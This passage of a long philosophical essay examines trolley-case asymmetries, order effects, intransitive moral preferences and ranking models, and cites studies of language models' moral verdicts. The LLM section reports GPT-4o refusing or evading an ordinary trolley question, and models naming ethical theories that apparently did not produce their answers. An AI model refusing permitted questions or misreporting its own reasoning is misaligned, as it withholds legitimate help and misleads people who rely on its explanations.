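In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, but philosophers have mostly started from the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley and may not push the man.

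In Philippa Foot's original 1967 version of the switch case, the person choosing is the driver of a runaway tram. Foot argued that the driver may steer towards one person because he will kill either five people or one, and killing one is less bad. Judith Jarvis Thomson added the footbridge in 1976, and in 1985 she put a bystander at the switch. Foot's explanation doesn't cover the bystander, who kills nobody if he does nothing. Researchers don't always distinguish the two versions. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes a tool for giving psychological tests to language models, uses Thomson's wording of the driver's case. A model may answer differently about the bystander.

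Thomson's 1985 paper also contains the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five. The trolley would still kill them if the one man on the side track weren't large enough to stop it. The bystander just turns a switch, but his plan works only if the trolley hits the man.

The largest survey of the three cases, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), had 70,000 participants. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. But the participants were volunteers on a popular website, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men, which may partly explain the high figure for the footbridge. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found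 that, in a smaller sample, 65% approved of the sacrifice in the switch case and only 27% on the footbridge.

On Awad's averages, between 30% and 49% of participants gave the textbook pair of verdicts, approving of turning the trolley but not of pushing the man. The minimum is the gap between the two approval rates (81 − 51), and the maximum is the share who didn't approve of pushing. At least half of the participants therefore didn't draw the distinction that philosophers are trying to explain. A model that learned the majority verdict from this survey would permit the sacrifice in all three cases, while a model that learned it from the smaller sample would condemn the push.

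### Four ways to fit the pair

Suppose that the labels permit turning the trolley and forbid pushing the man. A compact model has four options:

- It can permit both, on the principle that the bystander should minimise deaths.
- It can forbid both, on the principle that he may not kill one person to save others.
- It can add a feature that separates the cases.
- It can store one of the verdicts as an exception.

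Thomson herself came to think that the bystander may not turn the trolley either. In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), she imagines that he could also turn the trolley onto himself. She thinks he may not then kill the lone worker to save the five, since he could save them by giving up his own life. Morality doesn't require him to die for them, so he may let the trolley run on. But if he wouldn't have given up his own life, she argues, he can't decently take the worker's when he is unable to turn the trolley onto himself. She thinks turning the trolley seems acceptable because flipping a switch is a much less drastic way to kill someone than a shove, so we more easily overlook that it is a killing.

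The two verdicts alone don't favour any of these options, so a learner has to look at other cases. Philosophers have proposed three main features to explain the difference: whether the agent uses the victim as a means, whether he uses personal force (the force of his own muscles, as in a shove), and whether he creates a new threat or redirects an existing one. The table adds three cases to the original ones. In the trapdoor case, the bystander drops the man from the footbridge by remote control. In the collision case, the bystander has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time, and knocks a man to his death on the way. In the last case, a surgeon kills a healthy patient for his organs.

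| Case | Victim used as a means | Personal force | New threat | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | No | Permissible |
| Loop | Yes, arguably | No | No | Permissible |
| Collision | No | Yes | Yes | Permissible |
| Trapdoor | Yes | No | Yes | Divided |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wrong |

If we leave out the trapdoor, on which people are divided, "permit everything" gets two of the five verdicts wrong and "forbid everything" gets three wrong. A rule against using people as a means fails only on the loop. A rule against personal force and a rule against new threats each fail only on the collision. Two rules fit all five verdicts. One forbids using someone as a means *by personal force*, and the other forbids doing so *by creating a new threat*. They differ only on the trapdoor, so a model trained without trapdoor cases would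 have no basis for choosing between them. If the model's inputs included only the number of deaths, it couldn't represent either rule.

As with waiting times in the hospital's records, the extra feature shortens the overall description only if it explains enough verdicts. If the data contained only trolley cases, the shortest description might well be "minimise deaths", with the footbridge as an exception. But people also object to framing an innocent man to prevent a riot and to experimenting on patients without their consent. A rule against using people as a means would help explain those verdicts too. A learner trained on a broad set of cases is therefore more likely to keep the distinction than one trained only on trolley cases.

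### Means, force and threats

The traditional explanation of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. The bystander's plan at the switch doesn't need the worker on the side track and would go better without him, whereas the plan on the footbridge depends on using the man to stop the trolley.

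The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail thinks that people apply something like this doctrine without knowing it, much as they follow rules of grammar that they can't state. In his account, a person who hears about a case first builds a mental diagram of the act, with its causes, its timing and what the agent intends. In the footbridge case, pushing the man is a battery committed to save the five. In the switch case, the battery is a side effect of turning the trolley. Mikhail tested this with two versions of the loop. In one, the man's body stops the trolley, and in the other a heavy object behind him does, so his death is a side effect. In a web study he published with Marc Hauser and others in 2007, 56% of participants permitted turning the trolley in the first version and 72% in the second. Since neither version involves a push, the 16-point gap is good evidence that using someone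 as a means matters to people. Most participants who judged the switch and footbridge cases differently couldn't give a principle that would justify the difference, so asking people which feature they used may not reveal it.

But the feature seems too weak to explain the whole difference. In Awad's survey, approval fell by 9 points from the switch to the loop, where the main change is that the man's death becomes useful. It fell by another 21 points from the loop to the footbridge, where the bystander also has to push the man and creates a new threat.

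Joshua Greene and colleagues separated these factors in "Pushing Moral Buttons" (2009). When the bystander had to push the man with his hands, 31% approved, and when he used a pole, 33% did, so touching the man made little difference. When he could drop the man through a trapdoor, 63% approved if the switch was far away and 59% if it was on the bridge, so distance made little difference either. Approval depended instead on whether the bystander used the force of his muscles, which they called personal force. Yet 81% approved in the collision case, where he also uses personal force. Greene concluded that personal force and intention interact, and that force counts against an act mainly when the agent uses it on someone as a means. In a replication in 45 countries (2022), Bence Bago and colleagues found the effect of personal force in every group of cultures, but the evidence for the interaction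 was inconclusive outside Western countries.

An additive model like the one in the kidney study couldn't represent this result, because it would have to count force equally against the collision and the push. It would need an extra weight that applies only when force and use as a means occur together.

The remaining candidate is the explanation Thomson gave in 1985. The bystander at the switch makes an existing threat to five people into a threat to one, whereas the man on the footbridge was in no danger from the trolley until the bystander pushed him. This explanation handles the loop well, since the bystander again only redirects the trolley. Thomson rejected the idea that use as a means explains the cases because she thought an extra bit of track behind the worker couldn't make a major moral difference. Frances Kamm found a case that counts against Thomson's explanation. The five are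 sitting on a large turntable, and the bystander can swing them out of the trolley's path, but the turntable will then crush someone standing beside it. Kamm thinks he is permitted to turn it, although he creates a new threat instead of redirecting the trolley.

Kamm keeps varying cases like this until she finds a principle that fits her judgments about all of them. Paulo quotes her advice to assume that "a different principle can account for all of the judgments" when a plausible one conflicts with some of them. A learner under coherence pressure does nearly the opposite, because it gives up a verdict once the principle that would save it becomes too long. For the loop, Kamm distinguishes acting *because* something will happen from acting *in order to* make it happen. A host may give a party because she knows her friends will help to clear up, without giving it in order to make them clear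 up. Similarly, the bystander turns the trolley to remove the threat from the front, because he knows the man will stop it from coming round the back. This distinction rescues the principle, but many people find it hard to apply. Anyone who suspects that our verdicts about the loop are partly noise will also suspect that Kamm has fitted her principle to that noise.

Some evidence supports that suspicion. In 2012 Matthew Liao and colleagues found that people were less willing to permit turning the trolley in the loop case after reading the footbridge case than after reading the switch case. So people's verdicts about the loop, which was supposed to decide between the features, depend partly on which case they compare it with.

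### The case for calling it a mistake

Greene thinks that the experiments undermine the verdict against pushing. His argument, put simply, is this:

1. People condemn pushing the man largely because it involves personal force.
2. Whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch makes no moral difference.
3. So their condemnation is poor evidence that pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley.

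Peter Singer supports the argument with an evolutionary account in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005). In his account, our ancestors lived in small groups where all violence was close and physical, so we inherited a strong aversion to it. We have no comparable aversion to killing people at a distance with a switch, because our ancestors had no such switches. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

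Peter Unger had challenged the asymmetry in a different way in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). He described emergencies with more than two options, in which an agent can, for instance, redirect a trolley towards a smaller group or use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. He reported that people who consider the options together often accept using the heavy man, even though they reject a similar act when the only alternative is doing nothing. He argued that if adding options nobody should take changes the verdict, the original verdict doesn't reflect our basic values. His evidence was informal, and Thomson's third option shifts intuitions in the opposite direction.

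Selim Berker replied to Greene and Singer in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). Much of their evidence at the time came from brain scans, which suggested that cases like the footbridge provoke more emotion. Berker argued that the scans contribute almost nothing to the conclusion. He thought it depends on the premise that personal force, or closeness, is morally irrelevant, and that we reach this premise by thinking about cases, the method Greene and Singer wanted to discredit. He added that a process that ignores personal force could also ignore something that does matter. Kamm's turntable was one of his examples of a harm that is up close and personal and still seems permissible.

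Berker seems right that no experiment could establish the second step of the argument, but experiments can establish the first, and this isn't trivial. Someone who condemns the push may believe that she objects to using people as a means. If she finds she doesn't object to the trapdoor, she has learned that using people as a means wasn't her reason, or not all of it.

The argument also supports a smaller revision than Greene and Singer want. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked highly educated participants to rate similar cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The push averaged 5.3, the trapdoor 4.5 and the switch 3.7, so replacing the push with a trapdoor removes half of the gap between the push and the switch. If personal force is irrelevant, a coherent judge should rate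 the push and the trapdoor alike, but the argument gives her no reason to rate the trapdoor like the switch. The other half of the gap may reflect the difference between a means and a side effect, and neither the evolutionary story nor the experiments on force show that this difference is irrelevant.

### What people do under the same pressure

People who judge the two cases one after the other also feel some pressure to be consistent, and their answers depend on which case comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their 2015 study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On average, participants rated turning the trolley 3.2 on the badness scale when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged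 it after one of the other cases. They rated pushing the man 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. Of those who saw the switch first, 24% rated the two acts equally bad, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first.

So someone who has just condemned the push tends to judge the switch more harshly, but someone who has just approved of turning the trolley rarely goes on to approve of pushing. Showing people the footbridge first makes more of them treat the cases alike, but this greater consistency isn't enough to show that their judgment has improved. They move towards forbidding both acts, which is Thomson's later view and the opposite of Greene's, without having heard an argument for it.

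Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the order effect by telling half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants were less likely to rate the two acts equally (39% did, against 54% of the others), but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the acts equally if they saw the switch first and 56% if they saw it second, though this group was small. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post about a later experiment, cautions that researchers have tested moral philosophers for only a handful of such effects.

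The order of the cases may also affect which principles people endorse. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 46% after the other, but the 2015 study didn't reproduce this. Among non-philosophers, however, the 2015 study found that 60% of those who had seen the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen the trapdoor, even though the doctrine treats the two cases the same way. The push probably made the contrast with the switch feel larger, and people attributed the difference to the principle they were offered. A neural network could make the same error if personal force and use as a means nearly always occurred together in its training data.

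In other experiments, people have revised their principles to fit a verdict. Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) gave participants who strongly endorsed doing whatever saves the most lives a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks that would be wrong. After this single counterexample, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change was still there hours later. A model with a heavy penalty for complexity would tend to keep the principle and overrule the one conflicting verdict. The participants' response is reasonable if they trust their verdict about the case much more than the principle, but the experiment doesn't show that this trust is justified.

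Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell put such findings into a general theory in "Deontological Coherence" (2016). They apply Thagard's account of coherence to ordinary moral judgment, treating rights and duties, as well as consequences, as constraints. A person's principles affect her view of a case, but her view of the case can also change her principles and even her factual beliefs. For example, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto (2013) found that people who thought an act such as pushing the man was wrong also tended to think it less likely to work. That makes their beliefs more coherent, because they no longer have to choose between the rule and the five lives, but it doesn't change whether the act would work.

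### How language models judge the pair

Most recent language models keep the difference, though they disagree about where it lies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put all three cases to five models. With reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting, the majority of each model's three answers was as follows:

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
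| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| GPT-5.5 | Permissible | Not permissible | Not permissible |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permissible | Permissible | Not permissible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Gemini's verdicts fit a principle of minimising deaths. Claude's and GPT-5.5's fit a ban on using people as a means, and DeepSeek's and Qwen's fit a rule about personal force or new threats. But DeepSeek and Qwen both condemned the push on the grounds that it treats the man merely as a means. Without something like Kamm's account of the loop, that reason conflicts with their verdict on the loop. All five models also labelled their verdict on the switch utilitarian, and the four that condemned the push labelled that verdict deontological. These four may be applying a different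 theory to each case, which is closer to storing an exception than to finding one principle that covers both.

A model's stated reason may have little to do with what produced its answer. Across all 100 scenarios, turning on the reasoning mode changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts, but between 9% and 19% of the ethical theories it named. Madur warns that the models were almost certainly trained on text about the trolley problem, so they may be repeating the usual answers. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found a similar pattern in Delphi, an older model, whose answers to such dilemmas were mostly, but not entirely, consistent with a ban on harming people as a means.

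The wording of the question can also create or remove the asymmetry. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four older OpenAI models with several prompts. When the prompt described the switch case in full, the models endorsed turning the trolley in 94% to 100% of answers. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never endorsed pushing the man, while o3 did in 43% of answers and o3-mini in 71%. But when the question was "Is it morally permissible?" instead of "Should I?", GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing him 92% of the time. The two questions aren't equivalent, since an act can be permissible without being advisable, but a difference this large suggests the model has no settled view.

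Some answers that could be taken for moral judgments were refusals or evasions. GPT-4o endorsed turning the trolley in only 14% of its answers to a prompt that named the trolley problem, because it usually refused or avoided the question. Nine days earlier, the same version had endorsed it in 30% of answers to the same prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters. A researcher who counted refusals as disapproval would have mistaken them for evidence of a moral principle. People are also sensitive to order and wording, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are more sensitive than people.

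### Telling correction from erasure

Suppose a model initially permits flipping the switch but not pushing the man, and after training for coherence it permits both. The training may have corrected the model by stopping it from responding to an irrelevant feature, or it may have erased the model's ability to respond to a relevant one. The verdicts on the two original cases are the same either way.

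Models sometimes lose distinctions that matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four models matched people's ratings on 30 moral scenarios, but the models' ratings barely changed when small changes in wording altered what a scenario meant. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that one model's probability of sacrificing some people to save others rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in text as the numbers became more favourable. When the same dilemmas were shown as images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers were. The model's answers were more uniform because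 they no longer depended on how many people would die.

A test would therefore have to measure how verdicts change when one feature changes, not just whether the model agrees with people on the original cases. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared 22 models with 132 people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* and found that models that agreed with people about a basic dilemma didn't necessarily change their verdicts as people did when its details changed. Spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule had the largest effect on most models, whereas people responded more to whether the victims were their own family.

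Researchers could test the model before and after coherence training on pairs of trolley cases that each isolate one feature. If the training removed only the influence of personal force, the model should now give the same verdict on the push and the trapdoor, but its verdicts on the two versions of the loop, where either the man's body or a heavy object stops the trolley, should differ as much as before. It should also still condemn the surgeon and object to experiments on patients who haven't consented. If it now permits those, it has lost the distinction between a means and a side effect altogether.

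This would show which feature the training removed, but someone would still have to judge whether that feature matters. The best available evidence would come from people who have seen the isolated pairs and the arguments about them. Researchers could show half of them the switch case first and the other half the footbridge case first, then ask them again some weeks later. If both groups settled on the same verdict and accepted what it implies for the surgeon case, that would be some evidence that the model's change was a correction. If their verdicts still depended on which case they had read first, either group's agreement with the model would be weak evidence.

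## Should circular moral preferences be forced into a ranking?

Forcing circular moral preferences into a ranking is an improvement if the circularity comes from noise. But some people give the same circular answers every time, and ranking their preferences then means rejecting at least one judgment without evidence that it is the mistaken one. A few philosophers think that every judgment in certain cycles is correct.

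### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

The woman who would treat Ana before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Ana may be following a reasonable rule. Suppose she is a doctor who thinks the years of life a patient would gain matter most. Her estimates are rough, so when two patients' gains differ by three years or less, she first treats whoever has waited longer.

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited |
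|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 12 | 4 |
| Carl | 14 | 2 |

Ben would gain only two years more than Ana, so the doctor chooses Ana, who has waited longer. The doctor chooses Ben over Carl for the same reason. But Carl would gain four years more than Ana, so the doctor chooses Carl over Ana.

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who treats small differences in applicants' intelligence scores in this way. Tversky then looked for the same pattern in choices between gambles, which ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He screened 18 students, kept the eight whose first choices suggested a cycle, and had them compare every pair of gambles 20 times. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds in 85% of choices between the two extremes.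 Tversky concluded that five of the eight had violated transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. When he explained the rule to the participants, they were almost certain they had followed it.

### Cycles that nobody holds

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

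One person's choices can produce the same pattern over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine an academic adviser who is offered two places to meet her student and picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Over several weeks she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She has a ranking every day, but it changes with where she is teaching.

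There is a test for whether changing rankings could explain someone's choices. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so the three probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. For any mixture of rankings, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1. Here it is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce her choices. If she chose C over A only 60% of the time, the total would be exactly 1, and she could be using the ranking ABC 40% of the time, BCA 30% and CAB 30%.

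When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants failed it by a statistically significant margin. They also tested 18 new, unscreened participants on three sets of gambles, and only one person failed significantly, on two of the sets. But *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports Bayesian analyses of four replications that found strong evidence against the idea that changing rankings explained the choices of about a quarter of participants. So some people probably do have circular preferences, at least with gambles designed to produce them.

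The evidence on moral choices points more towards rankings. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test in which the choices of all 28 people were compatible with a single ranking plus noise, and also with rankings that changed. The changing rankings explained the data better overall, and a single ranking with only a little noise fit the data poorly.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues gave 1,745 people 21 versions of a dilemma about ending a war. In one version, six million soldiers would die unless the army bombed civilians, and every civilian killed would save two soldiers. Participants could kill no civilians, three million, or a number in between. The researchers then checked whether each person's 21 answers could all come from one ranking of the outcomes. Depending on whether the soldiers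 and civilians had supported the war, between 71% and 78% of participants never contradicted themselves, while simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. This consistency is impressive, but the dilemma involved only two quantities and, unlike Tversky's gambles, was not designed to tempt people into cycles.

### What a single score does to a cycle

Many preference models can't represent a cycle, whatever its cause. The Bradley–Terry model, which the kidney researchers used, gives each option a score s and predicts

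P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that giving each option a score rules out cycles because scores are numbers. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If researchers compare every pair equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest score. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, each option wins an average of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 of its two comparisons. All three scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for someone with no preferences, even though this person's three preferences are fairly firm.

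If C beats A only 60% of the time, the win totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, so the model ranks them in that order.

| Comparison | The person's choices | The model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model is most confident about A and C, the one pair on which it disagrees with her. It favours A because A did well against B and C did badly against B, and this indirect evidence outweighs her direct verdicts.

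The disagreement is larger if nobody asks her about A and C. The model, fitted only to the other two pairs, reproduces both 70% figures exactly and predicts that she will choose A over C 84% of the time. That dataset shows no sign of a cycle, and researchers with thousands of options usually collect judgments on only a small share of the possible pairs.

### Could a moral cycle be correct?

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" is not transitive. Their best-known examples are sequences of pains, such as one that starts with two years of torture at an intensity of 100. Each later pain is one point less intense and lasts twice as long, so the hundredth is a faint ache with an intensity of 1 that lasts about 10³⁰ years.

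1. Each pain is better than the next, because the next is barely milder and lasts twice as long.
2. The faint ache is better than the torture, however long it lasts.
3. If "better than" is transitive, the first claim implies that the torture is better than the ache.

So if "better than" is transitive, the first two claims can't both be true. Temkin and Rachels keep them both and reject transitivity.

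A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these 100 verdicts (99 between neighbours and one between the two ends) would give every pain the same score, because each wins once and loses once. A model given the intensities and durations could score the pains differently. If it multiplied the two, it would match every verdict about neighbours except the last, where the products are equal, and would rank the ache as vastly worse than the torture. If it used a formula in which extra time adds less and less harm, up to a limit set by the intensity, it could match the verdict about torture and contradict some of the others. The designer's choice of formula would settle a question on which philosophers disagree.

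Similar cycles arise when people weigh the severity of a harm against the number of people who suffer it. Many people think that no number of headaches is as bad as one death, but that enough cases of a slightly lesser harm can outweigh a greater one. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 people and found that such intuitions were widespread. *Intransitive Ethics* argues that any minimally plausible ethical theory generates cycles, and that even act utilitarianism avoids them only in its least plausible version.

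Frances Kamm described a different kind of intransitivity in "Supererogation and Obligation" (1985). A version of her argument uses three ways to spend an afternoon: staying at home, keeping a promise to have lunch with a friend, and giving a kidney to a stranger who will otherwise die. I may break the promise to give the kidney. I may also stay at home instead of giving the kidney, because the sacrifice is more than morality demands. But I may not stay at home instead of keeping the promise.

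Judgments about what a person may choose can form a cycle even when the options have a consistent order from best to worst. Giving the kidney may be best, going to lunch second and staying at home worst, with a separate permission to avoid great sacrifices. If the labels record what a person may choose, a single score for each option can't reproduce them, because whether someone may stay at home depends on what else they could do.

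### Arguments for transitivity

John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. Anyone who understands "taller than" knows that it is transitive, and he thinks the same holds for "better than". If he is right, at least one verdict in the pain sequence is false, but we can't tell from his argument which one. A critic could also restate the puzzle as a question about which pain we have most reason to choose, which the logic of "better" doesn't settle.

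Michael Huemer offers another argument in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008). Suppose that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and that the three don't affect one another's value. Each item in the combination of A, B and C is then better than the corresponding item in the combination of B, C and A, so the first combination should be better. But the two combinations are the same, and nothing is better than itself. Temkin can reply that how good something is may depend on what we compare it with, in which case we can't add up the results of separate comparisons.

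Jacob Nebel (2018) constructs sequences that mix good and bad experiences, using the same sort of step as the original sequence. Anyone who accepts these steps has to conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good. That is impossible, so some of the steps must be false, however plausible they look. This is a reason to distrust the steps in the original sequence too.

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, argues that even without assuming transitivity, we have strong reason to reject the combination of claims in such a sequence. If we compare each pain directly with the torture, the second pain is worse than the torture and the hundredth isn't. So somewhere in between, one pain is worse than the torture and the next isn't, although the next is barely milder and lasts twice as long. I find this the most persuasive reply, because Temkin and Rachels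 can't avoid the sudden change by giving up transitivity.

Another response is to deny that each pain is definitely better than the next. Two neighbouring pains might be incomparable, or "better" might be too vague to apply. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz (2018) show that both proposals can preserve transitivity, but the incomparability or vagueness has to be extreme to block the argument in its usual form.

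People do seem to treat some options as neither better, worse nor exactly equal. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, discuss a choice between careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Someone may think neither career is better, and still think so when two extra holidays are added to the legal career, even though she prefers the legal career with the holidays to the one without. If she thought the two careers were exactly equal, the holidays would make her prefer the legal one. In Messerli and Reuter's experiments, a significant majority of people judged hard cases this way. These judgments don't form a cycle, but they can look like one when researchers make people pick an option every time, because people may then pick almost at random.

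Even if some moral truths are circular, we may not be able to recognise them. The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that error is the best explanation of any particular cycle in our intuitions, because our moral judgment is too unreliable to tell real cycles from mistakes. This is convincing for occasional cycles among options that people find hard to compare, but less so for the pain sequence, where people can be confident of every verdict, so any error would have to be systematic. One possible source of systematic error is that nobody can imagine 10³⁰ years of anything. Horta (2014) adds that Temkin's conclusions are awkward for his own moral realism, since they challenge the idea that our intuitions track a moral reality independent of our preferences.

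### The money pump

The usual practical argument against circular preferences is that they make a person exploitable. In the simple version, which Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) summarise, she pays a little to swap C for B, then pays again to swap B for A, and again to swap A for C. She ends up with C again and less money. But if she foresees this, she can refuse to trade.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains a version that works against someone who looks ahead. Let A⁻ be A minus a small fee. The person gets three offers in order:

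- First, she can take A⁻ or go on.
- If she goes on, she can take B or go on again.
- At the end, she must take either A or C.

She reasons backwards from the last choice, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. So the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, and she takes A⁻. She has paid a fee for A, which she could have had for nothing by waiting.

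The argument depends on these premises:

1. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. The fee is so small that she still prefers A⁻ to B.
3. A rational person with these preferences predicts her later choices and picks whichever option leads to the result she prefers.
4. A rational person doesn't knowingly pay for something that her own later choices could give her for nothing.

Together the premises imply that nobody with these preferences can be fully rational. Critics mostly attack the third premise, arguing that someone with these preferences could resolve at the start to wait for A and keep to that plan, even though she would prefer C when the time came. Gustafsson replies that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible, so an earlier plan gives her no reason to take the option she likes less.

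A risk of losing money doesn't show that a moral judgment is false. A person who never breaks a promise is easy to exploit too, and that isn't evidence against keeping promises. The argument is stronger if we replace the fee with a harm to somebody else. Suppose A⁻ means treating Ana and also giving another patient a painful injection that does no good. A doctor who acted on her circular verdicts could cause pointless pain, which is a moral objection to acting on them. But she could avoid this by giving up any one of the three verdicts, or by sticking to a plan. The objection therefore doesn't show which verdict is mistaken, or even that one of them is.

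Designers do have a reason to avoid cycles in a system that makes many decisions in a row, since someone could lead it through a series of choices back to where it started. This reason concerns safe design, so it would hold even if Temkin were right about value.

### Models that keep the cycle

A model can represent cycles if it gives each option more than one number. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces a general preference model, which describes each option by a list of numbers and uses these lists to compute a score for each pair. The score for A against B is always the negative of the score for B against A. With two numbers per option, A, B and C can be placed on a circle, like 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, so that each option beats the next one clockwise. If the circle has a suitable radius, the model predicts all three 70% figures exactly. On datasets built to contain cycles,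 the researchers found that such models predicted preferences better than Bradley–Terry models.

A model that can represent a cycle still needs a way to choose when all three options are available. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the choice as a game. In its simplest form, the model looks for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the equal cycle, the model picks each option a third of the time. If C beats A only 60% of the time, the model picks A and C 40% of the time each and B 20%. Choosing at random may be reasonable for two drafts of a letter, and a lottery might be fair to Ana, Ben and Carl, but it would not be fair to decide at random whether to torture somebody.

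Another approach is to separate the part of the data that fits a ranking from the part that doesn't. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced a method for this called HodgeRank. In the unequal cycle, measured in points above an even split, A beats B by 20, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 10. With three options, the cyclic part of each comparison is the average, 16.7 points. Subtracting it leaves a ranking in which A leads B by 3.3 points, B leads C by 3.3, and A leads C by 6.7.

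These leads are almost the same as the Bradley–Terry predictions of 53%, 53% and 57%. But HodgeRank also measures how much of the data the ranking explains, which here is about 7% of the total squared margins. In the equal cycle, the ranking explains nothing. For larger sets of options, HodgeRank separates cycles among three options from longer cycles that don't appear in any group of three. The pain sequence is one of these longer cycles if people have compared only neighbours and the two ends.

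*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* similarly separates preferences into transitive and cyclic parts to train language models. With the parts separate, a designer can still use the ranking and can send pairs with a large cyclic part back to the people who judged them.

### Do larger models have fewer cycles?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They then estimated how often a model's choices among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply as models got larger and was below 1% for the largest. A single score per outcome also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

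Choosing at random produces a cycle in 25% of sets of three options. If a model had one true ranking but departed from it on each pair independently with probability e, the rate of cycles would be e(1 − e). Departing on 10% of pairs would therefore produce cycles in 9% of sets, and a rate below 1% suggests departures on only about 1% of pairs.

This is good evidence that the largest models' choices mostly fit a ranking, but random sets of three are a weak test for the cycles that interest philosophers. Suppose a model compared all 100 pains and always preferred the shorter, more intense one, except that it preferred the faint ache to the torture. Only 98 of the 161,700 possible sets of three (0.06%) would contain a cycle. The model would make the judgments that trouble Temkin and still look almost perfectly transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues use a similar example to show that counting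 cycles can be misleading.

The models also had to pick one outcome in each pair. Regenwetter and colleagues object to this format in human experiments because people can't report that they are indifferent, and the same objection applies here. A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a ranking is good, since a model that always preferred the outcome with the longer description would produce almost no cycles.

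### When to use the ranking

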